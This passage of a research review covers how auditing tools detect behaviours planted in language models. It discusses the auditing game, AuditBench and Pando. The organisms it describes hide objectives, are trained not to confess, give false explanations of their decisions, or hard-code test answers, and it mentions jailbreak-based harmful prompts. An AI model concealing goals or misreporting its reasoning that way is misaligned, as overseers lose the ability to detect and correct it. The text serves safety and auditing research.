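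For an organism trained on risky financial advice, Patchscope produced words such as "stocks", "options" and "investments". When steered, the organism answered a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist with a pitch for high-growth stocks. Between 20% and 80% of the top 20 Patchscope words related to the planted topic, depending on the kind of organism and the model.

They then asked GPT-5, working as an agent, to find out what each organism had been trained to do. Some agents received the readings of the shift, and others could only talk to the models. A second language model graded their answers from 1 to 5. An answer had to identify the broad topic to get a 2 and give specific details to score higher.

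| Agent | Prompts it could send | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With the activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Without them | 50 | 39% | 1% |

Minder and colleagues suspected overfitting. If every fine-tuning document is about cakes, a model can lower its loss by always making cake-related words more likely. To test this, they replaced only the component of the organism's activation along δ with the original model's value. The loss on the fine-tuning documents rose in all three models. It fell on ordinary text in two of them, so the shift had been making their predictions on that text worse. The third, Gemma 3 1B, had changed so much in fine-tuning that swapping along other directions also did damage.

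Ordinary chat training left little or no trace of this kind. The planted topic stood out even when the researchers compared the organisms with the original pretrained models, where the difference also included all the chat training. They concluded that the traces are artificially strong and that these organisms are unrealistic case studies for the effects of normal post-training.

Cloud and Slocum share this worry but give reasons not to dismiss narrow fine-tuning. The post-training of frontier models is itself much narrower than pretraining, and some companies let customers fine-tune models on narrow data. A model with a tendency to scheme might also show signs of it when it is not scheming. If so, a strong constant trace would be realistic, but nobody yet knows whether such models would have one.

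### The same behaviour planted in seven ways

The 33 organisms differed in both behaviour and training recipe, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to plant the same three behaviours in two base models, OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B. The behaviours were giving false advice about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, and mentioning submarines in military discussions.

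Six of the methods fine-tune a finished model on transcripts, synthetic documents or preference pairs, either alone or mixed with an equal amount of unrelated data. The seventh, integrated DPO, imitates how a behaviour might arise during real post-training. OLMo's training data is public, so the researchers reran its original preference stage on about 378,000 pairs. They had changed or added fewer than 2.5% of these pairs to favour the behaviour. For Gemma, they added a similar stage after its post-training.

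This makes 42 models. Fourteen repeats of the cake models with the data in a different order and five submarine models trained on a second dataset bring the total to 61.

A model that mentions submarines in every answer is easier to detect than one that mentions them occasionally, whatever the training method. Szablewski and colleagues therefore matched expression rates across training methods. They took 435 prompts that should trigger the behaviour, measured the share of replies that showed it, and adjusted the learning rate and amount of data until the rates were roughly equal. The rates were about 30% for cakes, 12% for Italian food and 75% for submarines, and almost all were within six percentage points of the rate for integrated DPO. On unrelated prompts, the behaviour appeared in 0.14% of replies on average. AuditBench also varies its training methods, but does not match expression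 rates.

As a further check, the researchers had a language model guess each behaviour from ordinary outputs. It did fairly well on the OLMo submarine models trained on synthetic documents, so they left submarine models of that kind out of the main results.

They then applied four interpretability methods to the differences between each organism and an earlier checkpoint: the logit lens, the Jacobian lens, steering and activation oracles. The Jacobian lens is a version of the logit lens that corrects for how representations change between layers. Activation oracles are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. For steering and the oracles, a language model that had not been told the behaviour had to infer it from the results. For the two lenses, a judge that had been told the behaviour counted the relevant words.

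The logit lens results for the submarine models show how much the recipe can matter. The right-hand column gives the average probability that the lens assigned at OLMo's last layer to words related to the behaviour.

| Training method | Expression rate | Probability on related words |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated DPO | 80.5% | 0.03 |
| DPO, mixed with unrelated data | 77.5% | 0.10 |
| DPO alone | 74.9% | 0.21 |
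| Transcripts, mixed with unrelated data | 76.6% | 0.16 |
| Transcripts alone | 75.2% | 0.69 |

The readings differ by a factor of 20, and the model that mentions submarines most often is the hardest to read. Integrated DPO was also the least or second least readable in nearly every comparison using activation oracles and steering. One exception was the logit lens on Italian food, where scores were no higher than noise.

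Beyond that, the ranking of the training methods depended on the behaviour, the interpretability method and the base model. When Szablewski and colleagues had a language model write new submarine data from scratch, the models trained on it mentioned submarines about as often but were generally harder to interpret. Changing the order of the training data made little difference, although they tested this only on the cake models, which were already hard to interpret.

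All these scores depend on having an earlier checkpoint for comparison. When the researchers applied the logit lens to the most readable submarine model without this comparison, the probability on related words fell from 0.69 to about 0.00001. Outsiders who audit a released frontier model usually have no earlier checkpoint. The developer has one, but two checkpoints of a frontier model may differ by far more than one planted behaviour.

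Szablewski and colleagues also tried an SAE on 12 of the Gemma organisms. On prompts unrelated to the behaviour, only one organism scored above the noise (0.062 against 0.057). They used a single SAE with ready-made descriptions of its latents, so a better SAE might find more.

### Behaviours learned from another model's answers

Distillation made the behaviours much harder to read. In distillation, an organism (the teacher) answers a set of prompts, and a clean model (the student) trains on the answers. Szablewski and colleagues always used a student with a different base model from its teacher's, because a student with the same base model might have picked up traits from seemingly unrelated text, as the cat-loving organism did from numbers.

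At matched expression rates, activation oracles averaged 16.3% on students of trained teachers and 41.1% on the trained organisms themselves, about 2.5 times as high. The oracles averaged 28.9% on students whose teachers were trained on transcripts, 21.7% when the teachers were trained on synthetic documents, and 5.6% when they were trained with DPO. All the students were trained on transcripts, so this difference must come mainly from what their teachers wrote.

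This lets benchmark builders make hard test cases with little compute. Students whose teachers were fine-tuned with ordinary DPO scored 6.0%, below the 10.8% for integrated DPO organisms. Fine-tuning takes about half an hour on one GPU, while integrated DPO takes about four hours on four faster GPUs.

Szablewski and colleagues suggest that fine-tuned organisms are easy to read partly because their training data has an unnatural style. A student learns the behaviour from answers in its teacher's normal style, so it does not pick up the unnatural one. This is hard to reconcile with the results for students whose teachers had no special training and only followed an instruction in their prompt. Those teachers' answers should also have looked natural, yet their students were much easier to read than the others. However, some of these students showed the behaviour more often on unrelated prompts,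 and some revealed it in their ordinary outputs, which confounds the comparison.

### Whether unrelated data hides the behaviour

Minder and colleagues recommend mixing as much unrelated data as possible into the training of model organisms. In their tests, adding one web text for every ten synthetic documents weakened the traces considerably, and with equal amounts of each, no agent achieved an average grade above 2. But dilution could also make a model learn the planted false facts less well, as happened with Llama 3.2 1B at the one-to-ten ratio, where the traces disappeared.

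Szablewski and colleagues used equal amounts and got mixed results. In eight comparisons between OLMo models, dilution substantially lowered the activation oracles' accuracy in two, raised it in two and left it about the same in four. Logit lens scores fell somewhat more often than they rose. Szablewski and colleagues conclude that a diluted organism is not necessarily a harder test.

Some of the disagreement may arise because only Szablewski and colleagues matched expression rates. They adjusted the training until the diluted model showed the behaviour about as often as the undiluted one, which sometimes took more examples. For the cake facts in OLMo, the diluted DPO run used about 6,750 examples of the behaviour, compared with about 2,700 in the undiluted run. The extra examples could have restored traces that dilution removed. Minder and colleagues kept the number of synthetic documents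 at 40,000 and added web text, without correcting for any weakening of the planted fact. They also diluted only synthetic documents, while most of the eight comparisons involve transcripts or preference pairs.

The evidence about recipes comes entirely from models with about one billion parameters and three harmless behaviours. Models of that size are probably too small for the deception or deliberate underperformance that auditors worry about. Integrated DPO also changes only one stage of training. Szablewski and colleagues expect behaviours from earlier stages to be harder to detect, but did not test this. Minder and colleagues found readable traces in models of up to 32 billion parameters, but how much the recipe matters at that size, let alone in a frontier model, is still unknown.

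### How firmly models hold planted facts

A planted fact is also more realistic if the model represents it the way it represents the rest of its knowledge. If a model repeats a planted fact but internally represents it as false, a tool could find the fact by detecting that mismatch, but the same tool would miss a mistaken belief from ordinary training because the model would represent it as true.

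Slocum and colleagues planted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. The facts ranged from plausible recent events to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. They compared synthetic documents with two alternatives, a persuasive system prompt and direct edits to the weights. The direct edits worked poorly throughout.

The first tests checked whether a model used the fact when it was indirectly relevant. The model with the false baking temperature, for example, had to write code for a smart oven and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Models trained on synthetic documents and models given the system prompt both used most of the facts in these tasks.

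The researchers challenged the models by telling them that their training had included something false, or by having another model argue against the fact for four turns. Models trained on synthetic documents mostly kept to the fact unless it was blatantly false, while those with the system prompt often gave it up. Longer reasoning, up to about 1,200 tokens, made almost no difference in Qwen3-32B. Models kept to some facts in one setting but not in another. For example, the model with the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as an error when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

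Slocum and colleagues also trained a linear probe to separate ordinary true statements from false ones, and applied it to the planted facts. The probe classified most of the planted facts as true, and the real facts they had replaced as false. But its results were much the same for the models with a system prompt, which abandoned the facts under pressure, so passing this probe is weak evidence that a model holds a fact firmly.

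In a stricter test, they planted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 topics with no planted facts. They trained probes on 59 topics to separate true from false statements and tested them on the remaining one. These probes identified most of the planted falsehoods but missed all those about events after the model's training data ended, and three of the five about plausible earlier events.

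This doesn't prove that the model disbelieved the facts the probes caught. Slocum and colleagues analysed one probe with an SAE and found that it relied partly on how normal a statement seemed. Their synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text does, and the probe may have detected that difference. A method could therefore find planted facts by the style of the documents used to teach them, which would not help with facts learned in other ways.

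Sutradhar and Roger looked for disbelief more directly, using the Jacobian lens on Qwen3-8B. They counted how often words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared in the middle layers while the model processed an answer that relied on a false fact. When the original model was given the fact only in its prompt, such words were much more frequent than normal. They were rare in models fine-tuned on documents about that fact, although these models still registered other false facts as false.

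The models trained to accept any fact in a tag had similarly low readings, but they gave up the fact more readily when a user disputed it. Like the probe, this internal measure suggested a firmer belief than the models' behaviour did.

It is uncertain how well these results extend to frontier models. Slocum and colleagues found that planted facts held at least as firmly in larger models as in smaller ones, within the range of sizes they tested. Sutradhar and Roger, whose largest model had 27 billion parameters, warn that more capable models may be better at detecting when a fact in the prompt conflicts with what they learned in training.

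Planting a fact can also change a model in unrelated ways. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether things such as Hogwarts and an invented "Ondari River" were real or fictional. Models fine-tuned on documents about a single false fact were worse than the original at telling real things from fictional ones, though their scores on standard benchmarks hardly changed. A tool that compares such a model with its original might therefore detect this side effect instead of the planted fact.

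## Auditing tools compared on models with planted behaviours

Three studies have compared auditing tools by giving them to an investigator and checking whether the investigator finds what researchers planted in a model organism. The studies cover white-box tools, which read or change a model's internals, and black-box tools, which use only its inputs and outputs.

### A blind audit by four teams

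In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran a blind auditing game at Anthropic. A red team gave a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku a hidden objective, and four other teams tried to find out what was wrong with it.

The objective was to do whatever reward models supposedly score highly, even when users would dislike it. Developers train reward models to imitate human ratings, then use them to score a language model's answers during training. The red team invented 52 scoring errors, such as higher marks for recipes that contain chocolate, and used synthetic documents to teach the model that reward models make them. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these errors. The model also began to exploit the other five, along with new errors described in a prompt, which suggests that it had learned a general objective and not just 47 separate habits.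 The red team also trained it to keep the objective secret.

Each of the four teams had to explain the model's odd habit of ending poems with a verse about the poem itself. To win, a team had to trace the habit to reward model errors and list more than 90% of those errors. Three teams received the model's weights and samples of its training data. About one in 10,000 pretraining texts was a synthetic document about reward models. The fourth team, from outside Anthropic, could only prompt the model.

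| Team | Access | What led to the objective | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and data | An SAE latent | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights and data | SAEs and prefilling | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and data, but no SAEs | Prefilling and text search | 10 |
| 4 | Prompts only | Not found | Over 70 |

Team 1, a single researcher, ran the model on the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" and looked at which SAE latents were active. One latent activated on texts about reward model errors, and the training texts that activated it most were the synthetic documents.

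Team 3 used prefilling, writing the start of the model's reply and letting the model continue. They began replies with a fake hidden scratchpad in which the model planned what not to mention. Some continuations referred to reward models and to an Oxford study, the fictional source of the 52 errors. The team was about to search the data for these terms, but first found the synthetic documents by searching for an invented name that the documents happened to reuse.

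Marks and colleagues later gave Team 1's sentence to a simple search tool that ranks texts by similarity of meaning, without using the audited model. The tool ranked a synthetic document 20th. The SAE may therefore have worked only as a search engine for the training data. The SAE did better than the search tool on other inputs, such as a transcript in which the model puts chocolate in a recipe, but the researchers who tried these already knew the answer.

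The game provides little evidence about which tools are best, because all three winning teams had the training data and Team 3 never used the weights. Team 1's speed also partly reflects how the organisers counted teams. They had planned a single team with SAEs, but made one member a separate team after that person solved the game in 90 minutes, before most of the others were awake.

Finding the objective did not require access to the data either. The model could list all 52 errors when asked directly about the Oxford study, but Team 4 never learned that the study existed.

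### An AI agent and 56 models

A game like this needs new people every time, because nobody can audit the same model blind twice. For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the teams with an AI agent. They planted each of 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, using either transcripts or synthetic documents, and then trained the models not to confess. For this second step they used either supervised fine-tuning on replies from which a language model had removed the confessions, or Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which also trained the models away from the original confessions and made them more secretive. Combining the two planting methods with the two training methods gave four models per behaviour, or 56 in all.

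The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, can always chat with the model it is auditing, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it also has one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it must list ten guesses, and the audit succeeds if any of them matches the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 16 audits for each model and configuration.

| Configuration | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
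| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues raw text with no chat formatting. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message instead of the assistant's. In the scaffolded versions, another language model writes 20 or 100 varied inputs, and the agent receives all the results at once. Petri automatically holds long test conversations with a model and summarises them.

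These figures are corrected. Sheshadri and colleagues first reported about 37% for chat alone and just over 50% for the best tools. They then found a mistake in the KTO data, where an average of 11.2% of the training pairs taught models to write the user's next message as part of their own reply. They retrained those models and repeated all the experiments, and their main conclusions stayed the same.

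### How the training recipe changed the results

The white-box tools were an SAE, the logit lens, activation oracles and two kinds of steering. They raised the agent's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average on models trained on documents and then given supervised training against confession. On the equivalent models trained on transcripts, the rate rose only from 33.5% to 34.4%. On KTO models, the tools lowered it by between three and four percentage points. Activation oracles and steering with a vector derived from prefills helped most, while the SAE and the logit lens helped little on any kind of model.

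The success of the black-box tools also depended on how the models were trained. Scaffolded text completion succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of audits on the two groups of document-trained models. Its overall rate was 58.0%, which implies an average of only about 31% on the transcript-trained models. These results support the warning by Marks and colleagues that text completion might work on their model only because its training documents stated the secret outright.

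Models trained with transcripts and KTO were the hardest to audit, with an average success rate of 22.2% across tools. On these models, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points. If the benchmark had included only document-trained models, the best tools would have looked nearly sufficient.

One commenter on AuditBench's forum post was surprised that the training against confession hurt black-box and white-box tools about equally. The training used prompts and prefills, so it might be expected to hurt black-box tools more. The commenter took the result as evidence against this kind of interpretability for auditing. Another replied that it is mainly evidence against current methods, because researchers have explored only a small part of what white-box tools could do.

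Tuning may explain part of the drop. Sheshadri and colleagues adjusted their tools on 12 of the 56 models, and none of those 12 had gone through KTO. Settings such as the filters on the SAE's output may therefore work better on models that hadn't gone through KTO than on those that had.

### Why useful evidence did not always help the agent

Full audits are expensive, so Sheshadri and colleagues first tested each tool's output without the agent. In one test, a language model read the output and made ten guesses about the planted behaviour. In another, a judge that knew the behaviour decided whether the output pointed to it. Some tools that did well in these tests failed to improve the agent's audits, which the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

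In two-thirds of the audits that offered plain text completion, the agent never used it. The agent succeeded only about 15% of the time with the plain version on the document-trained behaviours that the scaffolded version reliably revealed. Both versions do the same thing to the model, so the difference comes from how many inputs the agent tried and how varied they were.

Other tools distracted the auditing agent. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and asked many of their questions about Petri's themes, such as self-preservation. They found undue deference to users in 41 of 64 audits, compared with 17 with chat alone, but found a planted concern for animal welfare in only 37, compared with 60 with chat alone. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they did not have, which led the agent to follow false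 leads.

The agent also struggled to turn a clue into the right hypothesis. One model had learned to hard-code the answers to test cases when a programming problem was impossible. Its active SAE latents included one for the input and output formats of programming contests. That clue looks obvious to anyone who knows the planted behaviour, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code. A judge that knows the behaviour can therefore make a tool look more useful than it would be in an audit. Szablewski and colleagues used such a judge for their logit lens results, so those results measure how readable a behaviour is, not how likely an auditor is to find it.

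The SAE did help on a document-trained model that was sceptical of AI regulation. The agent identified this behaviour in one of 16 audits with chat alone and in eight with the SAE, whose latents pointed to AI governance. It succeeded in 14 audits with activation oracles and in 15 each with scaffolded prefilling and text completion. The researchers had tuned their tools on 12 models, including this one.

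A more capable agent than Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, might close some of the gap. Sheshadri and colleagues expect the choice of scaffold to matter less as agents improve. The ranking could then change too, since scaffolding currently does work that a better agent could do itself.

### Later results on AuditBench

*Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned several hundred models with known behaviours, then trained one small set of extra weights, the adapter, that makes any of them describe the behaviours it has learned. On AuditBench, the same agent succeeded in 59% of audits with the adapter, compared with 53% with the next-best tool and 44% with the best white-box tool. These figures predate the correction, so the 59% is not directly comparable with the 58.0% for scaffolded text completion.

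The adapter works best when it is trained on a version of the model that does not yet have the behaviour. For two AuditBench behaviours, 22% and 26% of its answers were then correct descriptions, compared with 8% and 10% when the training version already had the behaviour. Auditors of frontier models often lack an earlier version without the behaviour, so they may well face the harder case.

Shenoy and colleagues also tried the adapter on an open replica of the auditing game's model. Over 100 questions, the model revealed two of the 52 habits without the adapter and 16 with it. Even with the adapter, it never revealed the goal of pleasing reward models. This result would have lost the original game, which required finding the cause and more than 90% of the errors.

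Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026), in *WaXup*, found that this kind of training can lead the adapter to memorise the models it was trained on. They created extra training examples by averaging the weights of two fine-tuned models and combining their descriptions. On AuditBench's smaller Qwen3-14B models, this raised the share of correct descriptions by 4.7 percentage points.

The results of comparing a fine-tuned model with its original also depend on how the behaviour was planted. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) describes a white-box method that keeps only the strongest direction of the change in each weight matrix. It greatly improved results on models trained on documents but stayed near the baseline on models trained on transcripts. A black-box method that exaggerates the differences between the two models' next-token predictions did equally well.

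*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) addresses the narrower problem of checking for a behaviour that the auditor already suspects. The method fine-tunes the model on examples of the behaviour but updates only a small random share of the trainable weights. A model that already has the tendency should pick it up more easily than one that doesn't. The method separated seven AuditBench models from the original Qwen3-14B, even though the examples were merely related to the planted behaviours.

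They had screened 13 models and dropped six that did not show their planted behaviour clearly enough, which left those seven. If a model rarely shows its planted behaviour, an investigator's failure to find it is weak evidence against the tool. This is less of a problem for AuditBench's main results, because all 56 Llama models showed their planted behaviour more often than the original model did.

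### Whether white-box gains are only elicitation

An auditor with an SAE may find a hidden rule that an auditor without one misses only because the second auditor prompted the model poorly. If a better prompt would have elicited the rule, the comparison doesn't show that the SAE revealed something found only in the model's internals. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) calls this the elicitation confounder, and its benchmark controls for it by varying the descriptions models give of themselves.

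Their formal argument puts a limit on how much a white-box tool can add. Let D be the questions an auditor has asked and the model's answers, V the model's own explanation, W the tool's output, X a new question and Y the model's answer to it, yes or no. Let Acc* be the accuracy of the best possible predictor of Y. Then

0 ≤ Acc*(D, V, W) − Acc*(D, V) ≤ √(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X))

The term I is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much information about Y the tool's output adds to D, V and X. If it adds none, I is zero and the tool cannot improve the best possible prediction.

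The upper limit follows from Pinsker's inequality. If the tool's output changes the probability of "yes" from p to q, the accuracy of the best guess can rise by at most |q − p|. This shift is at most the square root of half the relative entropy between the two distributions, and the average relative entropy is I.

The upper limit is loose when I is above zero. It allows a gain of five percentage points when I is only 0.005 nats, less than 1% of the information in a fair coin toss. The lower limit is zero because an ideal predictor can ignore a useless tool. Real agents can do worse with a tool than without one, as AuditBench's agent did with honesty steering. They can also do better with a tool that adds no information, if it helps them interpret the answers they already have.

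### Decision trees with honest and misleading explanations

To test auditing tools, Zhong and colleagues fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car. Each input lists ten properties, and each model follows its own randomly drawn decision tree, which uses one to four of those properties. A third of the models learned to explain their decisions correctly, a third learned no explanations, and a third learned to cite a false rule based on entirely different properties.

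For every method, GPT-5.1 received the same ten inputs, the audited model's answers to them, and the output of one tool, and used these to write a rule. GPT-4.1 then applied the rule to 90 further inputs, and the score was the share of the audited model's answers it predicted correctly. The table gives the average accuracy for each kind of audited model.

| Extra information | No explanation | Correct explanation | False explanation |
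|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Plain gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| The model's explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| SAE | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

When models explained themselves correctly, asking them worked best. When they gave false explanations or none, the two gradient methods, plain gradients and relevance patching, raised accuracy by about three to five points. Plain gradients measure how strongly each property affects the choice between "yes" and "no", and relevance patching changes how that signal passes back through the network. The SAE, the logit lens and circuit tracing gave no reliable gain.

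The agents saw what the model said about its decisions only in the explanation row. The middle column therefore shows that a correct explanation helped more than any tool, but not whether a tool would help agents who already had that explanation.

Zhong and colleagues also examined what accounted for the variation in the tools' scores. Whether a property belonged to the planted rule accounted for 56% of the variation for relevance patching but 2% for the logit lens, where which property it was accounted for 47%. The logit lens mostly showed which properties were in the text, regardless of how the model used them.

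The gain in accuracy is harder to attribute entirely to the model's internals. Zhong and colleagues ran a simple program that used only the ten answers but was told that the rule was a decision tree. Its accuracy was 77.1% on models without explanations and 78.5% on those with false ones, where it was about level with relevance patching. GPT-5.1 had therefore not extracted all it could from the answers. Gradients did give better information about which properties mattered. On models without explanations, the score for naming the right properties was 78.4% for the agent with relevance patching, 68.0% for the tree program and 61.6% for the agent with no tool.

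An AI research agent then ran 78 experiments over about 25 hours to try to improve on these methods. It gained only one or two points over relevance patching and found no new source of information, despite trying SAE features, attention weights and other internal signals.

### Why the rankings differ

The three studies gave different investigators different jobs:

| | Auditing game | AuditBench | *Pando* |
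|---|---|---|---|
| Target | One objective in one Claude model | 14 behaviours in 56 models, 70B | Random rules in 720 models, 2B |
| Investigator | Teams of researchers | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.1 and GPT-4.1 |
| Budget | Up to about three days | 25,000 tokens | Ten fixed inputs |
| Success | Finds the cause and over 90% of the errors | One of ten guesses is right | Predicts new answers |

The fastest team in the auditing game found the answer with SAEs, but SAEs hardly helped in the other two studies. Differences in the targets and the SAEs could explain this. The teams in the game trained SAEs on data that included the synthetic documents, then used the latents to find those documents. AuditBench and *Pando* used SAEs for Llama and Gemma that other researchers had trained before anyone planted the behaviours. Such SAEs can have latents for AI regulation or programming contests, but not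 for a newly planted rule.

How well asking the model worked also depended on the target model. In *Pando*, prefilling the model's explanation was the best method when the model had learned to tell the truth and the worst when it had not. In AuditBench, the best black-box tools did well mainly on models that had been trained on descriptions of their own behaviour.

AuditBench's ranking partly reflects how it counts the agent's budget of 25,000 tokens. Tool outputs do not count towards the budget, and a single call to a scaffolded tool can return 100 replies, so these tools gave the agent many more samples of the model's behaviour than chat did. *Pando* gave every method the same ten inputs. When Zhong and colleagues reduced these to three, relevance patching's lead over no tool grew to about ten points for models that gave false explanations or none, and it shrank as they allowed more inputs.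 White-box tools may therefore look more valuable in tests that limit questions, and such tests are weak evidence of the tools' value to auditors who can ask as many as they like.

The size of a gain also depends on how it is scored. In *Pando*, relevance patching led by 4.7 points on predicting answers but by 16.8 points on naming the right properties, because an agent can know which properties matter and still get the thresholds wrong. In AuditBench, one right guess in ten is enough and the other nine are not penalised, whereas an auditor of a released model would have to decide which of the ten to believe.

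Some results agree across studies. The SAE and the logit lens added little in both AuditBench and *Pando*. Steering towards honesty did not help in AuditBench or in a brief test by Marks and colleagues. Text completion revealed more than user sampling in AuditBench and on the auditing game's model. But nobody has run the same full set of tools on all three testbeds, so this agreement is weak evidence that a ranking of tools would transfer to another kind of model.

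AuditBench did not test gradient attribution, the only white-box approach that worked in *Pando*. Gradient attribution needs a specific output to explain, such as "yes" instead of "no", so it would be hard to use in an open-ended audit, where the auditor does not yet know what is wrong with the model. None of the three studies tested natural language autoencoders, although *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes them as common in audits of models before release.

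## Downstream tasks and audits of released models as the alternative test

AuditBench and *Pando* score tools against something researchers planted. Another way to judge a method is to give it a practical task on an ordinary language model and compare it with simpler methods on the same task. This comparison doesn't require knowing how the model works. Google DeepMind's interpretability team adopted this approach after working on SAEs for most of 2024. Nanda, who leads the team, said in a December 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, that he had learned little in the first half of 2024, when the team was mainly trying to improve how well SAEs reconstruct activations.

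### Detecting harmful requests

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind tested whether SAEs help detect harmful intent in users' requests. They expected SAEs to have an advantage on unfamiliar prompts. An ordinary linear probe uses every dimension of an activation, so it can pick up accidental differences between the harmful and harmless training examples. A probe that uses only a few SAE latents has fewer ways to do this.

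The training set combined harmful requests from one public dataset with harmless ones from another. Smith and colleagues added jailbreaks, which are texts meant to make a model comply with requests it should refuse, to some of the harmful prompts. They also made some harmful-looking prompts harmless, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. The out-of-distribution test set used different datasets, different jailbreaks and different harmless instructions, such as repeating the text in capitals. The training set had 4,046 examples and the out-of-distribution set had 3,850. The probes read layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B.

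The linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the kinds of prompt it was trained on and 0.999 on new kinds. A single SAE latent could not fit the training data. Probes with about 20 latents could, and they did almost perfectly on new examples of the kinds of prompt in the training data. But they did distinctly worse on new kinds of prompt, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

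To test whether the SAEs lost information, Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the SAE reconstruction x̂ instead of the original activation x. The score fell by 0.002 on familiar kinds of prompt and by 0.048 on new kinds. On the new kinds, the probe ranked a harmless prompt above a harmful one about once in 20 comparisons, against once in 1,000 for a probe trained on x.

Smith and colleagues could not determine why the SAE probes did worse. Gemma might not represent harmful intent as a simple combination of a few features, in which case even a perfect SAE would not help. Or Gemma might use such a combination, but the SAEs failed to learn the features in it. Distinguishing these explanations would require knowing Gemma's true features.

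The SAEs helped the team check the data. One of the latents that best separated the two training sets responded to question marks, which revealed that only the harmless set contained questions. The team removed such differences before the main comparison, so the linear probes also benefited from this use of the SAEs.

The team decided to give SAE research a lower priority, partly because of this experiment. Other groups had also reported similar failures, and the few successes seemed to involve narrow or contrived tasks.

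### The same comparison on 113 datasets

One of those groups, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), compared probes on 113 yes-or-no tasks in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, such as whether a newspaper headline appeared on the front page. For each task, they chose the method that did best on validation data, as a practitioner might, and measured whether adding SAE probes to five ordinary methods improved results on separate test data.

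With plenty of training data, the practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. SAE probes gave no meaningful improvement when examples were scarce or one class was rare. They also did not meaningfully outperform logistic regression, an ordinary linear probe, when the researchers flipped some training labels.

SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression when the test prompts differed from the training prompts. In a task to detect the phrase "living room", a latent described as responding to mentions of living rooms scored 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 on French translations of them. The latent did not activate on the French phrase. Its description was accurate for English text but would have misled anyone who used the latent as a general detector.

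Kantamneni and colleagues also show how a weak comparison can make a method look useful. Their SAE probes normally use only the last token and beat the ordinary methods on 2.2% of datasets. In a test on 60 datasets, SAE probes that combined information from all tokens beat them 19.6% of the time. When the researchers also gave the ordinary methods a good way to combine tokens, that share fell to 8.7%.

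Tests of eight SAE designs from 2023 and 2024 showed no significant improvement in probing, although newer designs reconstruct activations better. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* therefore warns that reconstruction error may be a poor guide to usefulness.

### Detecting and steering 500 concepts

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on two tasks in Gemma 2 2B and 9B: detecting whether a text contains a given concept, and steering the model to include the concept in its replies. The 500 concepts came from existing descriptions of SAE latents, and another language model wrote texts with and without each one.

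For steering, a language model gave each reply three scores of 0, 1 or 2, for including the concept, following the user's instruction and being fluent. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any of them is zero, so a reply that repeats "Golden Gate Bridge" and ignores the question scores zero.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
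| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE, latent chosen with labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |
| SAE, latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |

Difference in means takes the average activation on texts with the concept and subtracts the average on texts without it. ReFT-r1, Wu and colleagues' own method, trains a single direction for both tasks. LoRA fine-tunes a small set of extra weights.

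The SAEs scored poorly on detection partly because their latents were badly described. When Wu and colleagues used labelled texts instead to choose the latents, the score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. But a classifier that used only word counts, and none of Gemma's activations, scored 0.914, so a high detection score is weak evidence that a method has found how the model represents a concept.

The methods also rank differently on the two tasks. Among the nine methods tested on both, the linear probe came second in detection but second to last in steering. The rank correlation between the tasks is only about 0.33, even though the models and concepts are the same. Downstream tasks therefore have their own transfer problem, since the best method for one task may be a bad choice for another.

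The steering ranking also depends on how researchers use each method. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) reports that SAEs come close to LoRA on AxBench if researchers select and label the latents with a supervised procedure, although SAEs were meant to make such supervision unnecessary. The improvement suggests that the original result partly measured how well Wu and colleagues could find the right latent.

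### What task results reveal about an explanation

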